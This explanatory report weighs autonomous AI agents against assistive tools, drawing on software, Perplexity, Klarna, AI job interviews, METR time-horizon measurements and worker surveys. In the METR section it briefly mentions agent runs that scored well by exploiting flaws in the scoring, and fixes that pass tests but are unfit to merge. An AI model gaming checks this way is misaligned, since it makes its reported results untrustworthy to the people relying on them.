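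The number of reversals can also grow even when their rate doesn't. At the firm with the target, reversals per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier number, while pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times. Reversals became a smaller share of pull requests, but the company still had more of them to deal with. If people review changes less closely, they may also take longer to find faults.

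Comparisons of merged pull requests also favour agents because the worst attempts have already been rejected and reviewers may have repaired some of the rest. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that people mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, which are harder to get wrong. An equal bug rate would therefore not show that agents make as few mistakes as people on the same tasks.

The open-source studies may exaggerate the damage to code quality. SonarQube's totals for warnings and complexity tend to rise as a project adds features, whoever writes the code. When He, Miller and colleagues accounted more closely for the growth of each project, adopting Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings. The complexity measure was also designed for code that people will read. If agents do most of the later maintenance, complexity that slows people down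 may matter less, though nobody has shown that agents are unaffected by it.

The settings differ as well. The open-source projects mostly used the tools of 2024 and 2025, often with only a few contributors to check the work. The firm with the target had newer models and automated reviewers, but its researchers had no data on outages, customer-reported defects, or how hard the code had become to change. He, Agarwal and colleagues therefore claim only that quality did not drop suddenly. Slow damage would not show up in their data yet, because the steepest rise in AI-written code came after November 2025 and the records end in April 2026.

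## Autonomous and assistive AI outside software

A developer can test an agent's code and undo the changes if it fails. Market reports and customer conversations can't be tested this way, so whoever delegates them has to either review the results closely or trust them and risk finding errors later.

### One question, two products

The closest comparison outside programming comes from Perplexity, which sells both kinds of tool. Its Search product answers questions briefly and cites sources. Its agent, Computer, launched in February 2026, browses the web, runs code, creates documents and works in other applications until it has a result to deliver. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using Perplexity's records from the three months after Computer's launch.

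People tend to give an agent bigger jobs than a search tool, so comparing average sessions would be misleading. Yang and colleagues instead looked for people who had opened a session in each product with almost the same words. They converted each opening query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept pairs with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Queries in a pair could differ by little more than punctuation or line breaks. The sample contained 10,000 pairs from 8,357 people.

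In these pairs, Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. The medians were 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. These figures measure how long the machine ran, so a slower agent that produced the same report would have had longer times. Users also stayed involved. Computer paused for their input in 38% of sessions, most often to ask for approval, and they sent it 5.3 messages per session, compared with 2.8 for Search.

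The researchers judged dissatisfaction by what the user did next, such as correcting the answer or asking again. Users showed clear dissatisfaction after 1.3% of Computer's responses and 2.9% of Search's, a 55% reduction. Including mild dissatisfaction, the rates were 10.8% and 16.6%, a 35% reduction. But as the marketing news site PPC Land points out, a user who accepts a polished but flawed document counts as satisfied. This probably favors Computer in the comparison, because a reader can spot a bad two-paragraph answer more easily than a wrong figure in a long report.

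Each pair comes from one person, which removes differences between users, but that person's reason for asking the same question twice may bias the comparison. Some people may have been unhappy with Search's answer and then tried Computer. Suppose that each product disappoints 10% of its users, and that 1,000 people try Search first. If half of the 100 disappointed users and a tenth of the 900 satisfied ones repeat their question in Computer, there will be 140 pairs. Search will have disappointed 50 of those people, or 36%, while Computer disappoints 10%, even though the products are equally good. Other people may have rerun an old question to try the new product, or wanted a quick answer one day and a finished document the next. The matching rule ignores which session came first.

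The researchers also kept only the Computer sessions in which the agent used a tool to do something, such as create a file or run code. Excluding sessions with only text replies raises the average running time and may remove some failures.

Search is also a weak baseline because it cannot carry out the work that follows the research. The matched comparison omits Perplexity's stronger assistive product, Comet Assistant, which works alongside the user in a web browser. The result therefore combines the value of autonomy with that of being able to create files and run code. Perplexity has an interest in the result, since three of the study's four authors work there and, as PPC Land notes, the agent is a paid product while Search is free. The study has not been peer reviewed.

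### Where the 87% saving comes from

Yang and colleagues estimate that the average task takes 269 minutes for a person with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, which saves 87% of the time and 94% of the cost. They estimated the time with Search without timing anyone, by going through the log of Computer's actions and assigning each one the minutes they thought a professional would need to do it by hand, such as 5 for a terminal command, 10 for editing a file and 15 for writing a new one. They counted research steps as zero minutes because Search would do them. The 36 minutes are the agent's 26 minutes of running time plus an assumed 10 minutes for the user to write the prompt and review the output.

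With this method, an agent's wasted effort counts as labour saved. If the agent writes a report in one go, the estimated time to do the same by hand is 15 minutes. If it makes three mistakes and edits the file three times to fix them, the estimate rises to 45 minutes, although the user gets the same report. The method also largely guarantees the study's finding that savings grow with the number of steps, because it assumes that almost every extra action other than research would take a human more time.

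As a check, the researchers asked a language model to estimate the manual time from the query alone, and its estimates averaged 227 minutes. They also interviewed 25 active Computer users, whose median estimate was that the agent made them about 25 times as fast. The agent would still save time if the estimated manual time were seven times too high, or if overseeing the agent took 24 times as long as assumed.

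These checks still assume that the user needed all the work the agent did. Someone who only wanted the answer got it from Search in seconds, so the agent would not have saved them four hours of labour. By the researchers' figures, Search is cheaper whenever the remaining manual work takes less than about 18 minutes.

Checking an agent's work can take more time than the agent saves. PPC Land describes a November 2025 study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford that compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks. The agents were much faster but did worse work, and automation slowed people down by 17.7% when verification time was included.

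Yang and colleagues think the wider range of work people attempt with an agent matters more than speed. They report that 59% of Computer queries fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% of Search queries. But they inferred each person's occupation from the field that accounted for most of their Search queries, and this method itself makes Search look closer to the person's job. A more reliable result is that half of Computer queries asked for something new, such as a report or a program, compared with 26% of Search queries. Some of this is probably task substitution, as in METR's second trial, so valuing the work at the wages needed to do it by hand overstates its value.

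### Customer service

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers who had help from an AI assistant. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, the workers resolved 14% more issues per hour, and novices gained the most. That is about 12% less time per issue. An AI that handles whole conversations could save as much labour by resolving 12% of them without a worker, if all conversations took equally long and its failures created no extra work.

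In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, 2.3 million in all, and resolved them in under two minutes on average, CX Dive reports. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the assistant did the work of 700 employees, according to Finextra. The company had shrunk from 5,000 staff to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left, and he hoped to reach 2,000.

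In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna was hiring so that customers could always reach a person. According to FinTech Weekly's *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring*, his reason was that AI had cut costs but the quality fell short of the company's standards.

Klarna's AI was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month, so "reverses course" overstates what happened. The new workers would log in remotely, in what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber-type of setup". He hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna used through outside firms, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Much of the planned hiring would therefore replace other people, not the AI. Sacra's investor research, *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, reports that by early 2026 Klarna said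 the AI was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff. *Klarna’s AI Customer Service Roadmap* (Wilson, 2026) reports that, as of July, Klarna used AI for routine, repeated requests and people for complex or sensitive ones.

Klarna stopped relying on AI alone but kept autonomous AI for most conversations. Its gains are less clear because the company reported the figures itself, without a comparison group. The share of chats that AI handles can also overstate the share of work it saves. If AI handles the easier two-thirds of chats, which would take staff 4 minutes each, and leaves them the third that take 16 minutes each, it saves only a third of the time they would have spent on chats.

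The figures also do not compare the AI with staff who have an AI assistant, which is the comparison needed to measure the autonomy premium. They leave out some of the time spent checking the AI's work, too. Customers receive its answers before anyone at the company has read them, so they have to notice the mistakes themselves, and Klarna's accounts do not include the time they lose.

### Job interviews

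A large randomised experiment provides much better evidence about handing a whole conversation to AI. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two.

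The AI interviewed applicants by phone, told them at the start that it was an AI, and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes and covered up to 14 topics, such as work experience and willingness to commute. Follow-up questions depended on the applicant's answers. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

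The main comparison covers 40,103 applications assigned to the AI and 13,557 assigned to a person:

| Per 1,000 applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after one month | 46 | 54 |

Offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%, and these differences are all very unlikely to be due to chance. The results count everyone assigned to the AI group, including applicants whose interviews failed. About 5% of interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical trouble. Among the firm's recruiters who were surveyed, 61% had predicted that the AI's interviews would be lower in quality.

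Recruiters may have made more offers because they were more lenient towards people they had not interviewed themselves, and they did give the AI's interviews higher scores. But among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group were still employed a month after starting, compared with 57% of the other group, so the extra hires were not obviously worse. A later version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

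Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more useful information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human recruiters, who more often ended an interview early. Speed may also have contributed, because applicants often apply to several firms at once and the AI could interview them as soon as they received the invitation. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI.

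The recruiters in the comparison group had no AI during interviews, so the experiment compares automation with unaided work. Software that reminded human recruiters of missing topics might have achieved some of the AI's advantage if that advantage came from covering more topics, but an assistant could not have matched it if it came from being available at any hour. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it shows that an autonomous AI can do this job well, but not how much autonomy adds over assistance.

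*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian also took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. However, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and the firm had no role in the analysis.

### Which tasks suit an agent

Yang and colleagues' cost model seems to favour agents for longer tasks, because it assumes that an agent takes more effort to brief and check than a search tool but less effort for each step of the work. Agents can still suit job interviews and routine support chats, which are short, because the same preparation serves many of them. A recruitment firm can use one interview guide for every applicant, so if it spent 200 hours preparing the AI, that would come to 18 seconds for each of 40,000 applicants. Someone who wants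 a single market report has to brief the agent for that report alone.

The model also uses a fixed checking time per task, although longer outputs usually take longer to check. Suppose briefing an agent takes 10 minutes and each step it performs saves 2.4 minutes of manual work. If checking takes no time, the agent saves time overall from the fifth step. If checking takes 2 minutes per step, the net saving falls to 0.4 minutes per step, and the agent saves time overall only after 25 steps. If checking a step takes as long as doing it manually, the agent never saves time.

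Checking the interviews took fairly little extra work because a recruiter had to assess every applicant anyway. Even so, Jabarian and Henkel found that the backlog moved from scheduling and holding interviews to evaluating them, much as code review became a bottleneck in software companies. A poor interview also did limited damage, because the test and the recruiter's decision could still prevent a bad hire.

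Companies probably automated these tasks first because they looked easy, so a few successes cannot establish which features matter. Jabarian and Henkel emphasise consistency. When many recruiters conduct the same interview differently, some of the variation in applicants' results is noise, and using a single AI reduces it. That advantage would be smaller in a one-off research task.

Debt collection is a counterexample. Choi and colleagues (2025), cited by Jabarian and Henkel, found AI agents less effective than human callers, even though the calls are repetitive and a lender can easily check whether the borrower has paid. Perhaps borrowers find it easier to stall a machine, whereas job applicants already have a reason to answer its questions.

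## How long a task agents can complete alone

An agent saves its user time only on tasks it completes often enough to be worth trying, and it fails more often on longer tasks. METR measures this with the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

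### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then runs the AI on each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that scored well only by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

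METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with task length on a logarithmic scale:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the success rate is one half), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 289 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. On the fitted curve, the odds of failure are (t/h)^k, where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. At an 80% success rate these odds are ¼, so k = ln 4 ÷ ln(289/27), or about 0.585, and the odds of failure grow by about half each time the task doubles in length. For a one-hour task, the odds are (60/289)^0.585, or 0.40, which gives a success rate of 1/1.40, or 71%. For an eight-hour task, the success rate is 43%.

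The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, as one of the method's designers stressed in a note for METR (2026). It does not measure how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

A success rate of 50% is also an average over tasks of similar length, some of which an agent completes much more reliably than others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

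### From four minutes to a working week

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives most of the following series from METR's chart:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

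The original study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, so METR had slightly overstated both the horizons and their growth.

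By then METR's enlarged suite had few tasks that were hard enough for the best models. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR called the suite "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

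*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November. It added much longer tasks, but the times people would need to complete them are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

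The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human completion times were systematically off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about two to eleven hours.

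*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the shape of the curve. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 falls in the range where difficulty hardly rises, so a small change in success on short tasks could change it greatly. For the same reason, the success rates of 71% and 43% are only illustrative. METR's interval for the model's 50% horizon was also wide, running from under two hours to more than twenty.

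In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is too low a bar and that a graph based on it leaves out reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. The reliability a user needs depends on how serious a failure would be. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes, about a fifth of the minimum estimate for its 50% horizon. If the curve for Opus 4.5 held for very short tasks, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks of under two minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, but it expects a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

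### When handing over a task saves time

Suppose a task takes a developer M minutes by hand. To delegate it, she spends S minutes specifying what she wants and R minutes reviewing the result. If the result is wrong, she throws it away and does the task herself. With a success rate of p, the task takes her S + R + (1 − p)M minutes on average. That is less than M when

S + R < pM.

The agent's running time does not appear, on the assumption that she can do something else meanwhile. For Opus 4.5, the curve gives these limits:

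| Length of task by hand | Success rate | Limit on specifying and reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 22 minutes |
| 1 hour | 71% | 43 minutes |
| 8 hours | 43% | 205 minutes |
| 16 hours | 33% | 318 minutes |

An agent can therefore be worth trying on a task it will probably fail. It fails the 16-hour task two times in three, yet the developer still saves time on average if she can specify the task and review the result in under five hours.

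As tasks get longer, however, the limit shrinks as a share of the manual time. If specifying and reviewing always took half as long as doing the work, delegation would save time only on tasks with a success rate above 50%, those shorter than the 50% horizon. If they took 80% as long, it would save time only on tasks shorter than the 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore more relevant to users who check slowly, while those who check quickly can delegate tasks well beyond the 50% horizon.

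Better models raise the limits. Mythos Preview has a time horizon of 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. With those horizons, it would complete about 64% of eight-hour tasks, and the limit would rise from 205 minutes to 308. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the measurements.

Quick checking helps in two ways. Suppose the eight-hour task takes 30 minutes to specify and 60 to review. With Opus 4.5, the developer spends an average of 365 minutes on it, a saving of 115. If an automated test rejects every failed attempt before she looks at it, she reviews only the successes and saves 149 minutes. She can also let the agent try again with almost no extra work. If attempts were independent, a second try would raise a 50% success rate to 75%. But with GPT-5's pattern, and assuming that it succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results,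 a second try raises the rate only to 58%, because the agent never completes a third of the tasks.

Errors that get past the reviewer have the opposite effect. If a share q of failures goes unnoticed and each eventually costs L minutes, the condition becomes

S + R < pM − (1 − p)q(L − M).

If one in five failures on the one-hour task goes unnoticed, and each of those takes ten hours to fix, the limit falls from 43 minutes to 12. A more careful review would catch more of these failures, but it would also use up some of the 12 minutes.

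Working on many tasks in parallel changes the size of the gain but not the break-even point. A developer with a long list of tasks can start several agents, keep the successful results and set the failures aside instead of redoing them. Each finished task then takes (S + R)/p minutes of her time, which is less than M under the same condition as before. In the eight-hour example, that is 211 minutes, so she finishes 2.3 times as many tasks as she would by hand, compared with 1.3 times as many if she redoes the failures. The larger figure assumes that the failed tasks can wait and that the tasks the agents complete are worth as much as the others. It also assumes that she loses no time switching between agents, since any such time would add to S + R.

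The rule also depends on whose time M is. METR times people who are new to the code, and thinks its figures probably overstate how long professionals take to do the same work in their own jobs. Suppose a developer who knows the project needs 20 minutes for a task that METR times at an hour. The agent's chance of success is still 71%, but her limit falls from 43 minutes to 14. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions estimates that specialists can be up to ten times as fast. At ten times the speed, her limit would be about 4 minutes.

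METR has also tried to find the break-even point between agents and people in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human labour achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value for money. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail.

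Unlike the rule above, the expenditure horizon includes the cost of running the AI and its experiments, which can be substantial in research. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

In METR's task suite, a program usually checks whether the agent has succeeded. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

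In METR's preliminary tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent attempted 18 real tasks and passed the automated tests on 38% of them. None of these solutions was ready to merge, and they often lacked documentation or tests.

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Maintainers who reviewed the agents' fixes would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers rejecting some human fixes too. The agents tested dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The agents also could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and some of the rejected fixes may have needed only small changes.

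The effect on the break-even point depends on how much of a rejected fix the developer can keep. Suppose that half of the agent's apparent successes on a one-hour task are unfit to merge. If she has to redo them all herself, the success rate falls to 36% and the break-even point falls from 43 minutes to 21. If she can repair each one in 20 minutes, the break-even point is still about 36 minutes. Test scores may therefore overstate the time an agent saves by much less than they overstate what it can finish alone.

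### Freelance projects and office work

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to several other differences between paid work and METR's tasks that METR itself lists. The tasks involve no coordination with other people or agents, seldom require making good use of a limited resource, and mistakes in them rarely carry a penalty. A program must also be able to score them, which excludes most work that depends on taste or judgement. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence of how much work AI might take over. That goes too far, because many programming tasks do come with a clear description and a set of tests, but his list is a good guide to where the scores are least likely to apply.

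In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on work that clients had paid freelancers to do. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Agents received the client's brief and files, and evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept their work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

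The median project had taken a freelancer about 11.5 hours. GPT-5 would have completed about 28% of software tasks of that length if its curve on the original METR tasks was as steep as Opus 4.5's. The completion rate on these projects was only 2.5%, largely because many of them required drawings, 3D models or video, which agents that mainly write code and run commands handle badly. By the break-even rule, a 2.5% chance of saving 11.5 hours justifies only 17 minutes of specifying and reviewing. The 2.5% rate describes the agents of October 2025 and is not an estimate of what agents could do a year later.

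Horizons also vary between fields that are easier to score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

Even in programming and AI research, agents seem to manage much shorter tasks at work than on the benchmark. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal tasks, Naam calculates that models reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

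Part of that gap comes from how the tasks were timed. If company specialists are ten times as fast as METR's testers, the gap shrinks to between three and four times. Naam, who argues against forecasts of very rapid progress, raised OpenAI's figure himself to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. But Newsroom America notes that OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

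METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI abilities, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR did rate designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Such work is hard to delegate because p is low and R is also large, since a reviewer needs nearly as much expertise and thought to recognise a good design as to produce one.

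### The same model as an assistant

The break-even rule so far compares delegation with doing the task by hand. For the autonomy premium, M has to be replaced by A, the time the developer would need if she used the same model as an assistant or interactive agent. If she also turns to the assistant when the agent fails, delegation pays when

S + R < pA.

If the assistant cuts a one-hour task to 30 minutes, the limit for Opus 4.5 falls from 43 minutes to 21.

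A better model changes both p, the agent's success rate, and A, the developer's time with the assistant. Suppose the next model completes 91% of one-hour tasks instead of 71%. If the developer still needs 30 minutes with the assistant, her limit for specifying and reviewing rises from 21 minutes to 27. But if the new model also cuts her assisted time to 20 minutes, the limit falls to 18. The agent can then complete longer tasks alone, but using it instead of the assistant saves her less time than before, unless specifying and reviewing have also become quicker.

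METR's tests measure p for well-defined tasks, and provide little information about S and R and none about A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, yet the developers in METR's first trial, who mostly used it or its predecessor, worked more slowly with AI. A long horizon is evidence that people can delegate more kinds of work, but the tests don't measure whether they would get more from the same model by staying to direct it. Delegation probably has the greatest advantage on long tasks that would take hours of a person's attention to direct and whose results can be checked in minutes.

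## What workers report and what their transcripts show

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their own gains from AI. They included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Half regularly used Claude Code, and the average respondent had seven months' experience with coding agents.

METR asked about speed and value separately. Respondents estimated how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times as long. To measure value, METR asked them to consider what they, their team or its leaders would find valuable, and worded the question in three ways. In one version, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their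 team would have to hire to replace them. The median gains in value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

### Why speed exceeds value

Because of task substitution, which METR had already seen in its second trial, a gain in speed can overstate the gain in value. Suppose a developer used to spend four hours a day coding and four on other work, such as meetings. AI makes her four times as fast at coding and no faster at the rest. If she still divides her day equally, she now does as much coding in four hours as she once did in 16. Her apparent gain depends on which set of tasks she compares:

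| Tasks compared | Time without AI | Time with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her old day's work | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | 1 + 4 = 5 hours | 1.6 times |
| Her new day's work | 16 + 4 = 20 hours | 4 + 4 = 8 hours | 2.5 times |

In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) argues that the true gain in value lies between these two figures. It is at least 1.6 because she could keep her old mix of tasks and complete 1.6 times as much of each, and she would choose a different mix only if it were worth more. It is at most 2.5 because, before AI, she could have done 1/2.5 of each part of the new mix in her eight hours. She preferred her old mix, so it must have been worth at least as much as that. If value is the square root of the product of coding output and other output, one of METR's examples, her gain is exactly 2.

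The argument assumes that doubling all her output doubles its value. It also assumes that she knows how much AI helps with each task and divides her time accordingly. People who misjudge their tools as badly as the developers in METR's first trial did can spend their time on the wrong tasks, and the gain in value could then fall below both figures.

The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) report that one of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. With earlier tools, it had not been worth the effort. Apps that would once have taken months now took minutes, but he had built almost none before, so they were probably not worth much to him.

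Substitution can exaggerate the autonomy premium in particular. Suppose a dashboard would take a researcher ten hours by hand, two hours with an assistant and 15 minutes of attention with an autonomous agent, and that she considers it worth one hour of her time. She builds it only if she has the agent. Comparing times suggests that the agent saved her an hour and 45 minutes over the assistant, but her real gain is 45 minutes, the hour the dashboard is worth to her minus the 15 minutes she spends on it.

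Such work seems to be common. Anthropic surveyed its own staff and found that 27% of their work with Claude would not otherwise have been done. This work is not always trivial. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought that a person would have needed four years. That figure is a poor measure of the fixes' value, because nobody would have spent four years on them, but they did make the company's service more reliable.

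### Reasons to doubt the answers

About 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR also recruited through GitHub, X and its staff's contacts, and paid about 70% of respondents an average of $200 each. The sample therefore does not represent technical workers in general.

People also found the questions hard. METR designed two of its questions so that their answers should agree. For example, someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half as much value without it. The answers differed noticeably. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of one company, employees who reported saving more hours with coding agents also tended to rate their productivity higher, with a correlation of 0.57, but both measures were self-reported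 and could be wrong even where they agreed.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them too cautious. Their work may also suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the view that they were more realistic.

METR also examined the seven people who had claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that METR doubted agents had. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR knew too little about the remaining two to judge.

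The gain respondents recalled for March 2025 also gives reason to doubt their estimates, because it is close to what the developers in METR's first trial expected from AI that spring, when it was in fact slowing them down. The rise from 1.3 to 2 would still be informative if respondents exaggerated by the same proportion every year, but nobody has checked whether they do.

METR also asked how much money people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of estimated salary, which seems consistent with a large productivity gain. But the question was hypothetical, and some people offered more than their entire estimated salary. METR did not ask for salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location. The offers could also be far below what the tools are worth to employers, who receive much of the benefit when staff get more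 done.

These answers don't show how autonomous agents compare with assistants, because every question compared working with AI to working without it. People who used Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains in value, but they may have been more enthusiastic about AI or had work better suited to it.

### What 5,305 transcripts show

Transcripts of people's sessions with an agent do not depend on memory. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it with Claude Code.

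METR used one language model to summarise each transcript and another to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work without AI. METR told the second model to exclude failed or abandoned tasks, the effort of setting up agents, and the repair of trivial bugs that an agent had introduced. To estimate the time with AI, METR added up the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message, counting each period once even if several agents were running.

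The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a "soft upper bound" on the true productivity gain. When METR compared the judge's time estimates with 34 human ones, the judge's were usually longer and typically off by a factor of two or three. The judge also tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. Several staff estimated their own savings for a few days, and all their figures were below the judge's.

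The way time with AI is measured probably raises the result too. If someone reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing anything to it, that time might not be counted, so the method can miss much of the time spent on review.

Task substitution also matters here. One employee looked back at eight pull requests and judged that he or she would not have done three and a half of them without AI. Those accounted for 47% of the estimated manual time. The transcripts also leave out work done outside Claude Code. The bound is soft because a person could, in principle, gain even more from AI on that work, though METR thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

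### Running several agents at once

The employee with the largest saving also ran the most agents at once:

| Employee | Average main agents at once | Estimated time saving | Hours a day with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.6 times | 11.3 |
| B | 1.52 | 6.3 times | 4.1 |
| C | 1.40 | 5.1 times | 3.9 |
| D | 1.17 | 3.9 times | 2.0 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.3 times | 3.0 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 times | 3.2 |
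| G | 1.05 | 2.1 times | 1.3 |

Employee A writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the result, so an agent can sometimes work alone for one to three hours or more while he starts other agents. He often has more than ten terminal windows open.

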